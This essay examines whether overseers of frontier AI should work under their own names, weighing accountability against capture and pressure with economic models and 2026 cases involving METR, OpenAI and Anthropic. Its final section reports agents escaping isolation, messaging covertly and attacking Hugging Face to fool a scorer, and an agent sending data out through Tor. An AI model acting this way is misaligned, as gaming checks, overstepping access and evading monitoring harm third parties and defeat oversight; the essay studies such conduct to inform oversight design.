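# Accountability and capture risk among the human and AI overseers of frontier models

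## Who checks frontier AI models, and what naming them changes

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build such models. These companies know far more about their models than outsiders do, and they earn money by releasing them, so governments, customers and researchers want somebody else to check the models.

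Overseers are the people, organisations and AI systems that check frontier models. Whether they should work under their own names is unsettled. Naming them makes them answerable for their work and can expose conflicts of interest or carelessness that anonymity would hide from outsiders, but it also makes them easier to threaten, reward or discredit.

### The kinds of overseer

An auditor examines a company's records, systems and claims to tell outsiders whether the claims are true or whether the company meets a standard. For example, an auditor can check whether a developer followed its own release rules by rerunning its internal capability tests, comparing the results with the developer's, and checking whether the required sign-off came before release. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very wide uncertainty, that work of this depth takes months and costs a million dollars or more.

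Evaluators measure the model itself. A team might spend three weeks sending it requests through an API, an interface that lets one program query another, to try to get working help with a new kind of cyberattack. A red-teamer plays the adversary, and the target need not be a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. The staff member was an embedded evaluator, an outsider with access similar to an employee's, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

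Government institutes do similar work with public money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before and after release, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In 2026 AISI tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated computer networks. The best, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

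Automated monitors watch activity as it happens. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its own test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff began reviewing the AI agent responsible within minutes. A monitor has no salary or reputation to lose, so naming matters mainly for the people who build it, choose what triggers it, and decide how to respond to its alerts.

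The jobs overlap a good deal, and METR does several of them. The two basic findings are a pass, which means the overseer found no serious problem, and an alarm, which means it found one.

### Accountability, capture and the four routes

An overseer is accountable if it must explain its work and can suffer consequences for doing it badly. It is captured if it has come to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of another outside party, instead of its mandate. Pressure is a threat, punishment or reward meant to change its findings. Pressure can lead to capture, but an honest overseer may resist it. Capture can also happen without pressure, when an overseer shares friends, funders and a way of seeing the problem with those it oversees.

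Frontier companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The paper, which is about bodies that a state would license to assess AI systems, warns of ideological capture as well as capture by industry.

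Money is the most familiar route to capture. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses "evaluator capture" only for the risk that comes from an evaluator's dependence on revenue from the companies it evaluates. There is little dispute about the crudest cases. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess. Brundage and colleagues think such rules are necessary but too weak, because an auditor on a fixed fee may still expect the next contract to depend on the current result. Money can also arrive indirectly. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the Forum's twelve member organisations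 are tied to the AI industry through wealthy donors and their foundations.

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs access to its models. Developers give outsiders access to unreleased models voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side", former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, often over a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers. Chan attributes both the short testing periods and the limited access to testers' dependence on developers' goodwill. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) describe researchers who rely on industry infrastructure as under implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access.

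Developers can influence individual evaluators through their career prospects, because the field is small and people move between developers and evaluators in both directions. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods but concede that long ones might leave too few qualified auditors. As a fallback, they would let recent company employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit that someone else leads. The Forum has a written independence standard, AEF-1, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He gives the example of a developer offering an evaluator a job at four times their current salary in the middle of an evaluation. These ties and loopholes do not prove that anyone changed a finding, but readers cannot rule it out if they do not know who did the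 work.

Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models also risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats from the developer, which is why some scholars want a legal safe harbour for them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics outside the industry have attacked the reputations of some evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds efforts to prevent AI catastrophe.

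Money and access mostly influence organisations, since organisations sign the contracts and receive the model, while job offers and personal attacks target individuals. The effect of putting a name on a report's cover therefore depends on the kind of pressure and on whose name it is.

### Who knows, what they know, and when

An overseer can be partly anonymous, because identifiability, which is whether others know who the overseer is, has at least three dimensions.

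The developer, the public, a supervising body such as a regulator or an accreditor, or any combination of these may know who evaluated a model. Brundage and colleagues report that third-party evaluators work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts and that the public sometimes never learns who they were. The developer knows because it signed the contract. The AI under test may also find out. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which an agent confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and the full name of a staff member.

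It also matters whether an evaluation names individuals or only institutions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) names five people behind a government institute's evaluation. AISI lists its 2026 assessment of the model Kimi K3, a joint project with its American counterpart CAISI, under only the names of the two institutes. Readers of that listing know which bodies to complain to, but not whose employment history to check.

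The effect of naming a checker depends partly on when it is named, which is the aspect people most easily overlook. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes rankings of AI models, has a "mystery shopper" policy. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), co-founder Micah Hill-Smith explained that when a lab supplies a private connection for testing, the model it provides may differ from the one customers get. So the company also opens accounts that the lab cannot trace to it, runs the same tests, and publishes the results under its own name. The labs know about the policy but cannot identify these accounts to give them better treatment. Hill-Smith said no lab had objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors cannot cheat either.

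Hidden accounts protect the test only for models that anyone can buy access to. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. Hidden accounts also leave open the possibility of financial influence, because Artificial Analysis sells private benchmarking to AI companies, although it takes no payment for a place in its public rankings.

### One report, four arrangements

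In a hypothetical case, three analysts at a small non-profit spend three weeks testing a newly released model. They report no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, so the model passes. In the second week, the lead analyst applies for a job at the model's developer without telling anyone at the non-profit. The cases below keep the text of the report the same but vary who knows who wrote it.

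| Arrangement | What the developer knows | What the public knows | What a supervising body knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open naming | Organisation and analysts, from the start | Organisation and analysts, from the start | Organisation and analysts, from the start |
| Confidential contract | Organisation and analysts, from the start | Neither | Neither |
| Escrowed identity | Organisation only | Organisation only | Organisation and analysts, from the start |
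| Delayed naming | Neither until publication, then both | Neither until publication, then both | Neither until publication, then both |

If evaluators are named publicly, a journalist who doubts a report that passed a model can look up the lead analyst, notice a few months later that she works for the developer, and ask when she applied. If the report had raised an alarm instead, the developer could have looked her up just as easily, rejected her application and briefed reporters against her.

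The confidential contract leaves the developer with all of that leverage and removes the journalist's means of checking. It seems to offer no protection against capture, however commercially convenient it may be.

With escrowed identity, a supervising body holds the analysts' names and can reveal them under set conditions. That body can ask about job applications and discipline a careless analyst, while a developer angry about an alarm does not know whom to go after. But the developer can still refuse to give the non-profit its next model. Anyone who knows the names can also break the secrecy, including an analyst who tells the developer who she is in the hope of a reward. Escrow should therefore work better against threats than against favours the analyst seeks.

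Delayed naming keeps the developer from pressuring the team, or giving it a specially prepared model, during the three weeks of testing. But the developer learns everything on publication day, and analysts who expect this may soften a warning while drafting it.

### Reputation or privacy

Forum AI, a company that evaluates how AI models handle politics, news and other contested subjects, makes the most direct case for naming evaluators. The company says in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that it uses no anonymous raters and treats reputation as part of its institutional design. Its experts have spent decades building public reputations, which they would put at risk by slanting a verdict to satisfy one client. The company argues that this makes "quiet capture, pressure, or expedient compromise" materially harder. Anonymous raters have no such stake because exposure would do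 them little harm.

This argument from incentives is reasonable, but it needs a link between the verdict and the named expert, and Forum AI's method weakens that link. The company's white paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), describes how a small internal group drafts the standards from long interviews with senior experts. A largely separate pool of specialists then applies the standards to sample answers, and engineers tune an automated judge until it reproduces the specialists' labels. The judge delivers the verdicts, and it does so fairly faithfully. On political neutrality it scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the famous experts lend their names to the standards, and a reader who found one verdict slanted could not easily hold a particular expert responsible for it.

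The company also has financial interests. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), it charges a monthly fee and offers AI companies data for training their models. Some of its experts are paid and others hold equity, and its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI company. These ties don't refute the argument about reputation, but they do mean that an overseer can have well-known experts and still be at risk of capture through money.

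Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) support the opposing view in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, arguing that it is hard to fully trust evaluators' independence or results when they lack privacy. Evaluators usually reach a proprietary model through an API that the developer runs, so the developer could record every question. It could then train the model on those questions, or tune it to the measure in use, raising the score without reducing the underlying danger. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test and changed the engine's behaviour to suit. Evaluators have little power to demand better terms because the developer can walk away.

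If an evaluator's activities were public, outsiders could check its quality. Bucknall and colleagues call this argument for openness compelling, but respond that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators without spoiling the tests.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bucknall and colleagues defend keeping test questions and methods private, but they do not argue for hiding anyone's name. Forum AI publishes its standards but keeps its test questions secret, for much the same reason. An evaluator could sign every report without showing the developer anything in advance. The case for hiding names relies on the same premise as the case for hiding questions, that a developer can act on whatever it can see.

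People still disagree about what can damage an overseer's reputation. If only careless or dishonest work can, a well-known name protects its owner, as Forum AI says. If a developer or a politician can also damage it in response to an honest alarm, the same name gives them a way to put pressure on the overseer. Auditors, judges, central bankers and peer reviewers have all worked under some version of this problem. The practical question is whether their experience offers an arrangement in which others can judge an overseer's work, but nobody can punish the overseer for an unwelcome finding.

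## The formal case for and against naming overseers

Dangerous models get through both when anonymity makes evaluators careless and when pressure silences them. A simple calculation shows how much damage this does, and four economic theories help explain when each is likely to be the bigger problem.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 20% of the AI models submitted for evaluation are dangerous, and a careful evaluator flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and the evaluator misses 20 of them. She also passes 760 of the 800 safe models. So 20 of the 780 models that pass are dangerous, which means a model that passes has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous.

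Now suppose the evaluators sign their reports and developers use the names to pressure them into dropping half of all alarms. Another 90 dangerous models and 20 safe ones pass, so 110 of the 890 models that pass are dangerous, or 12.4%. If the evaluators are anonymous instead, the pressure may disappear, but perhaps 40% of them pass everything unread because nobody can trace the work to them. Then 92 of the 868 models that pass are dangerous, or 10.6%.

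| Per 1,000 models | Dangerous models passed | All passes | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful, no pressure | 20 | 780 | 2.6% | 82% |
| Half of alarms suppressed | 110 | 890 | 12.4% | 82% |
| 40% pass everything unread | 92 | 868 | 10.6% | 82% |
| 10% always raise an alarm | 18 | 702 | 2.6% | 61% |

Signed reports do worse than anonymous ones here only because 50% is more than 40%. To see this, let h be the share of dangerous models that a careful evaluator catches. If pressure suppresses a share s of alarms, a dangerous model passes either because the evaluator missed it, with probability 1 − h, or because she caught it and then kept quiet, with probability sh:

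1 − h + sh = 1 − (1 − s)h

If a share s of evaluators are careless instead, a dangerous model passes either because it went to one of them, with probability s, or because a careful evaluator missed it, with probability (1 − s)(1 − h):

s + (1 − s)(1 − h) = 1 − (1 − s)h

The two results are identical. The same steps work for safe models, with the false alarm rate f in place of h. If d is the share of all models that are dangerous, the chance of danger after a pass is therefore the same in both cases:

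d[1 − (1 − s)h] / { d[1 − (1 − s)h] + (1 − d)[1 − (1 − s)f] }

So naming makes a pass more trustworthy only if it saves more alarms by reducing carelessness than it loses through suppression. Both problems can also occur together. If developers suppress half of all alarms and 40% of evaluators are still careless, only 30% of the alarms that careful work would have produced survive, and the chance that a model that passed is dangerous rises to 15.6%.

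Alarms lose much less of their reliability. Both problems remove true and false alarms in the same proportion, so the factor (1 − s) cancels out, and the share of models drawing an alarm that are dangerous stays at 82%. This assumes that developers fight every alarm equally hard. If they suppressed half of the true alarms and none of the false ones, the figure would drop to 69%.

Anonymity can also make alarms less reliable. If 10% of anonymous reporters always raise an alarm, perhaps because they dislike the developer or work for a rival, they raise 20 alarms about dangerous models and 80 about safe ones. The other 90% raise 162 about dangerous models and 36 about safe ones. Of the 298 alarms, 182 are true, or 61%. Passes remain as reliable as before, because the reporters who always raise an alarm never give one.

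Outsiders who see only totals would struggle to tell suppression from carelessness, since both reduce the number of alarms. Anyone who can link reports to the same evaluator has more evidence. A careful evaluator in this example would give 20 passes in a row less than 1% of the time, so such a run should prompt a closer look. A permanent code number would do in place of the evaluator's name, provided that somebody can act on what the record shows.

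### Reputation as a reason to work

The formal case for naming overseers starts from career concerns, the effect that hopes of future work have on effort today. The standard treatment is Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors but leaves the results qualitatively unchanged.

In Holmström's model, nobody knows how talented a manager is, including the manager. Each year's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. They cannot tie this year's pay to this year's output, so they set next year's pay according to how talented the manager seems. Extra effort raises later pay because some of the extra output looks like talent. Employers allow for the effort they expect, so on average it doesn't fool them, but a manager who slacked off would look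 less able than he is.

The strength of this incentive depends on how well output indicates talent. If talent and luck have equal variance, employers attribute half of any surprise in output to talent, so an extra $1,000 of output raises the next year's pay by $500. If luck has three times the variance of talent, the raise is $250. If employers cannot tell who produced the output, there is no raise.

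Two of these assumptions fit AI evaluation badly. Holmström's employers see the output before they set the next wage, but a missed danger may go unnoticed for years. Suppose readers of a signed report start out 60% sure that its author is careful, and that careless evaluators pass everything, as in the calculation above. If she passes a model, their confidence falls to 54% if nothing more comes to light, and to 13% if they learn that the model was dangerous. Concern for her reputation therefore gives an evaluator a strong reason to be careful about dangers that will surface soon, but a weak one for dangers that may surface after she has changed jobs.

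Holmström also assumes that employers want talent. A developer choosing who will test its next model may instead want an easy pass, or at least an evaluator who stays quiet. Career concerns would then encourage leniency, and more strongly the better the developer knew the evaluator's record. Forum AI's argument that experts protect their reputations is strongest when the people who hire them lose something if a verdict is wrong.

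### Pleasing whoever decides on reappointment

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares officials who must win re-election with officials who keep their jobs whatever they decide. An official makes one decision in each of two periods and knows which choice is right. Voters don't know, but they favour one choice, which is right more often than not. Most officials want what fully informed voters would want, and the rest want the opposite. All of them also like holding office.

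Suppose the option voters favour is right 60% of the time and 70% of officials share the voters' interests. An official with a secure job follows her own preference in both periods, which gives voters 1.4 right decisions on average. If she faces re-election and cares more about her job than about the decision, she picks the popular option in the first period. Voters learn nothing about her from that choice, so they get 0.6 right decisions in the first period and 0.7 in the second, for a total of 1.3. If she cares more about the decision, she follows her own preference, and voters can remove some of the bad officials by voting out those who made unpopular choices. The total is then 1.44, slightly more than with a secure official.

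The comparison changes if voters may find out before the election whether the first decision was right. When officials value staying in office twice as much as getting their way, a better than even chance of discovery can lead even bad officials to decide correctly in the first period. Voters then get 1.7 right decisions. If the chance is below one in four, officials may keep choosing whatever is popular. Between those two levels, elections restrain some bad officials some of the time.

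Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials should not face re-election when the public knows little about the issue, when finding the right answer takes substantial resources, and when evidence about past decisions arrives slowly. All three conditions describe AI evaluation fairly well. An evaluator may need access to a developer's next model within months, long before anyone discovers what she missed in the last one. She is also in a worse position than an elected official in one respect. Voters want the right decision even when they are mistaken about what it is, but a developer that controls her access may want a model to pass even when it knows the model is dangerous.

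Accountability can even cause the carelessness it is meant to prevent. In Maskin and Tirole's model, when officials must work to get information, those who face re-election are less likely to do so, since they can choose the popular option without any research. An evaluator who expects to lose access after raising an alarm has a similar reason to skip expensive tests. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that this is why monitoring bodies such as the US General Accounting Office usually don't answer to voters. A monitor who had to please the public would do little to expose politicians who were also pleasing the public.

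Still, this argument supports security of tenure, meaning that overseers cannot lose their jobs or pay over their decisions, but it does not support hiding their names. US federal judges, the paper's leading example of unaccountable officials, are appointed for life, and their names are public. The drawback of tenure is that voters cannot remove the 30% of officials who want the wrong thing, so Maskin and Tirole would give unaccountable officials less discretion.

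They would also leave the most important decisions to elected officials, who are less likely to compromise on those to win another term. An evaluator who thinks a mistake could kill thousands of people may likewise refuse to give a false pass, whatever it does to her career. If most evaluators are like that, renewable appointments do little harm and help to remove the others. But the basic theory treats every wrong decision as equally bad, and a missed danger could do far more damage than a needless delay. When the theory is extended to cases where the majority's choice can badly hurt a minority, it again favours officials with secure jobs, as long as the harm is likely or large enough.

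### Showing the verdict before the outcome

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that it helps when someone judging an expert sees how things turned out, but that also seeing what the expert recommended can make the expert's advice worse.

In his example, an expert must choose between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Half of all experts are good and half are bad, and no expert knows which kind she is. Bad experts can only guess. Good experts always recognise a case that calls for A, but when a case calls for B, they have to guess too. Every expert wants her employer to think she is good.

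If the employer sees only whether the choice was right, the expert does best by following her own evidence, and she is right five times in eight. If the employer also sees which option she chose, A is safer for her reputation even when her evidence points to B. Wrongly choosing B would prove her bad, because a good expert never misses an A, but even good experts sometimes choose A wrongly, because they have to guess when B is right. In the resulting equilibrium, experts ignore their evidence and are right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing about which experts are good.

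The conformity could also work against developers. In the calculation above, only careful evaluators raised alarms, so an alarm proved diligence. An evaluator who noticed this might sign a doubtful alarm to look thorough, especially if nobody could soon show that the model was safe. In other settings, a pass might look more expert. The problem arises when skill is much easier to see in one kind of case than in the other. In Prat's example, it goes away if good experts also recognise at least three quarters of the cases that call for B.

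Prat writes that "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure," and experts have little to fear if nobody sees the outcome. He finds that the more likely people are to observe a decision's consequences, the more safely they can observe the decision itself, and he infers that a decision should not become public before its consequences do. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, releases the papers behind a decision only after the government has carried it out. Economists have since tested his argument on US monetary policy meetings.

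AI evaluation cannot fully follow this advice, because people need to know whether a model passed before they use it. An institution could, however, publish a team's joint finding and withhold each member's judgement of the evidence until something is known about how the model behaves in use. That should reduce the temptation to play to an audience, but it would also mean waiting years to learn which evaluators were good. Prat acknowledges this conflict. Seeing an expert's choice helps an employer most in the same situations where it does the most harm for the expert to know in advance that the choice will be seen.

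His theory also omits outside pressure. In it, the expert cares only about what her employer thinks of her ability, and nobody threatens or bribes her.

### Bribes and threats together

Colombian drug cartels used to ask judges "plata o plomo?" (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) studies how bribes and threats work together. The threatened punishment need not be violent, and can include smear campaigns or harassment through the courts.

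Suppose that doing an interest group a favour would cost an official $100,000, counting both her conscience and the risk of getting caught. A group that can use only money must pay her $100,000. A group that can also credibly threaten her with $40,000 worth of harm needs to pay only $60,000, because she then ends up $40,000 worse off whether she gives in or refuses. In general, she accepts if the bribe is at least c − p, where c is her cost of giving in and p is the harm threatened. Threats make favours cheaper, so groups with less at stake can afford to buy them, and corruption becomes more common.

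Threats also deter good candidates. A post that pays $200,000 is worth only $160,000 to anyone who foresees the threat, so a candidate who could earn $170,000 elsewhere doesn't apply. Bribes alone would not have this effect, because an official can always turn down a bribe and be no worse off.

Much of this applies to AI evaluation. The promise of a job or another contract can serve as the bribe, and the loss of access or an attack on the evaluator's reputation as the threat. Skilled evaluators can often earn more at AI companies, so even a mild threat might drive some of them out. Dal Bó and colleagues also assume that the group knows whom to threaten. Publishing names makes threats easier to make, which in the theory leads to stronger threats, more corruption and less able officials. But the theory also assumes that recruiters can observe every applicant's ability and that nobody is careless.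 It therefore leaves out the main benefit of naming, and can show the harms but not whether the benefits outweigh them.

Rules against conflicts of interest, such as a ban on evaluators holding equity in the companies they assess, work by making bribery harder. Dal Bó and colleagues show that groups that remain active then rely more on threats. Pulejo and Querubín (2023) find some evidence of this substitution in *Plata y Plomo*, where better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption in public procurement but also faced more violence from criminals. The higher pay changed how politicians behaved in office but did not attract noticeably better ones. For AI evaluators, this suggests that better pay and stricter financial rules should come with protection against retaliation.

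Giving evaluators more power could have a similar side effect, because a group is more likely to find pressure worthwhile when the favour it wants is worth more. A group has little reason to threaten an evaluator whose alarm only adds a paragraph to a safety report, but it may well have reason to threaten one who can delay a valuable release for six months.

Dal Bó and colleagues also ask when officials should have legal immunity, a problem much like that of anonymity. Immunity protects honest officials from false accusations, but it also protects corrupt ones from true accusations. It mainly protects honest officials and reduces corruption when courts are bad at telling true accusations from false ones, but mostly protects corrupt officials when courts are good at it. By analogy, hiding evaluators' names makes more sense when nobody can reliably judge complaints against them. If a disciplinary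 body could do so, there would be less reason to hide names from that body, though not necessarily less reason to hide them from developers.

### Reports that nobody can trace

Threats are especially effective when whoever makes them seldom has to carry them out. Dal Bó and colleagues report that in June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

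In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) look for a way to make such threats burdensome for whoever makes them. In their model, an authority wants to act against wrongdoing, a potential whistleblower knows about it, and the wrongdoer can retaliate if the authority steps in. If the authority acts only after a report, acting reveals that somebody talked. The wrongdoer can therefore threaten to retaliate whenever the authority acts. If the threat works, the wrongdoer never has to carry it out, and an authority that responds too readily to reports stops receiving them.

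The remedy is to add noise by having the authority sometimes act when nobody has reported anything. A wrongdoer who sticks to the threat must then punish some people who kept quiet, which is a burden on the wrongdoer and makes silence less safe.

To apply the same idea in a survey, the software changes a fixed share of the "no" answers, chosen at random, to "yes" and leaves every "yes" unchanged. Heath calls this hard garbling in the slides for *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*. An older technique, randomised response, asks respondents to add the noise themselves, for example by flipping a coin before they answer.

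Suppose 10% of evaluators truly report that a developer pressed them to change a finding, and the software adds 20% of the others. The survey records 28% as having reported:

0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.28

Only 36% of the recorded reports are real (0.10 / 0.28), so anyone on the list can plausibly blame the software. Yet the analyst knows how much noise the software added and can remove it from the total:

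(0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.10

The survey recovers the true reporting rate without revealing who reported. It does not show whether the reports are accurate, and someone who wants to smear a developer can still falsely answer "yes".

A field experiment with a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer suggests that the protection makes a large difference. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about their direct supervisors' behaviour, according to VoxDev, and randomly assigned them to direct or garbled questions. Under direct questioning, 1.5% reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. Garbling raised these rates by 290%, 271% and 45%, to about 5.9%, 6.7% and 14.4%.

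In a later summary, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues add that neither leaving out workers' team identifiers nor trying to build rapport increased reporting. Workers were apparently reassured less by the removal of a detail that might identify them than by a guarantee that their answer would prove nothing even if exposed. AI evaluators might react differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that removing names from a form is enough to make people speak freely.

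Garbling needs many respondents, because the added noise makes estimates from small groups imprecise. With these figures, a garbled survey needs about three and a half times as many people to be as precise as a direct survey answered honestly. Among 20 evaluators, the estimate of 10% would have a standard error of more than 12 percentage points. The method therefore suits a survey across the whole field better than one at a single small non-profit.

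Blocking a model because of one garbled alarm would also be reckless, since the software might have generated nearly two in three of these alarms. A regulator could instead use garbled reports to decide which evaluations to inspect. It would then inspect some evaluations that nobody had complained about, so a developer that saw the inspectors arrive would not know whether anyone had complained.

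## OpenAI, Anthropic and their outside evaluators in 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate a serious incident, promised evaluators much deeper access, dismissed three of its own safety researchers and signed agreements with four evaluation groups. Anthropic made similar promises and argued with evaluators over similar terms. The outside investigators signed their report on the OpenAI incident, and some people at METR later faced public criticism for their personal ties. But the best-documented pressure on the report came from METR's need to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which would have been just as strong if nobody had signed the report.

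### The July incident and the August investigation

In early July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks with no valid solution, and they were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

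The outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. In it, three named investigators describe the attack and the terms on which they studied it. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR.

The day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR said a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI gave the team transcripts and let it talk to nine researchers. The team could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use that model either.

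The agreed scope probably limited the report more than any later edit did. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides settled on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they went on compromising its systems after 13 July, but even an honest investigator could not have examined either under these terms.

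OpenAI at first planned for two days on site and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators noted gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. The extra material corrected misunderstandings. For example, the investigators learned only on their third visit that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was an agent's name; they had thought it meant a stage of some project. The name usually referred to an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

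Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the team relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the reliance on AI agents as a paradox of investigating powerful AI. The investigators warn that their AI assistants made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and might have lied without anyone noticing. By signing, the three investigators became answerable for relying on these assistants, but their names don't help a reader tell which AI-written summaries were wrong.

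OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR kept the right to describe the terms of the work broadly. It states on the first page that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

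METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on strong relationships with AI companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive claims. It also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Two months earlier, METR had reported making no changes to its conclusions or tone after OpenAI reviewed its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

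This did not require anyone to threaten METR, because a developer that can decline to invite outside investigators next time has influence even if it never mentions the possibility. Hiding the investigators' names from the public would not have weakened that influence, since OpenAI had chosen METR and the three investigators were working in OpenAI's offices. Readers know what happened only because METR disclosed it in a footnote. If the organisation had been anonymous too, the footnote would have told them much less, because they could not have looked up METR's other dealings with OpenAI.

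### September's pledges and the criticism of METR

OpenAI had supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but most outside evaluators saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests this late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

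In September, both companies promised outside evaluators more independence and access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes this as a response to a similar pledge from Anthropic.

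The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September set out what such promises should mean. The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. They wanted developers to embed several organisations, let them publish their disagreements, and allow evaluators to speak directly to the company's board. To protect evaluators from retaliation, they asked for safeguards against vindictive lawsuits and for funding that would continue after unflattering findings.

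They offered AEF-1, the Forum's written standard, as an example of terms the whole industry could adopt. METR and the non-profit research lab Transluce were already using it. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff signed the letter in a personal capacity, alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories worked for groups that stood to gain from the access they were requesting. The conditions may still be reasonable, and readers can take this interest into account because the names are public.

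On the same day, Curi reported that critics had singled out individuals at METR for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would be policing. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

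The marriage bears on a possible conflict of interest. Because the investigators had signed their report, a reporter could notice the connection and METR could answer with a date. Based on that date, no investigator was married to a sitting board member during the work. The date does not show when OpenAI and Christiano began discussing the seat, which a thorough check for conflicts would also cover. Curi reports no evidence that the marriage affected any finding.

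METR's answer will also only work for a limited time. In November, after Christiano had joined the foundation's board, METR agreed to do more work at OpenAI. If the same investigator took part, the question would come up again, and METR would need to answer it with a rule about who steps aside.

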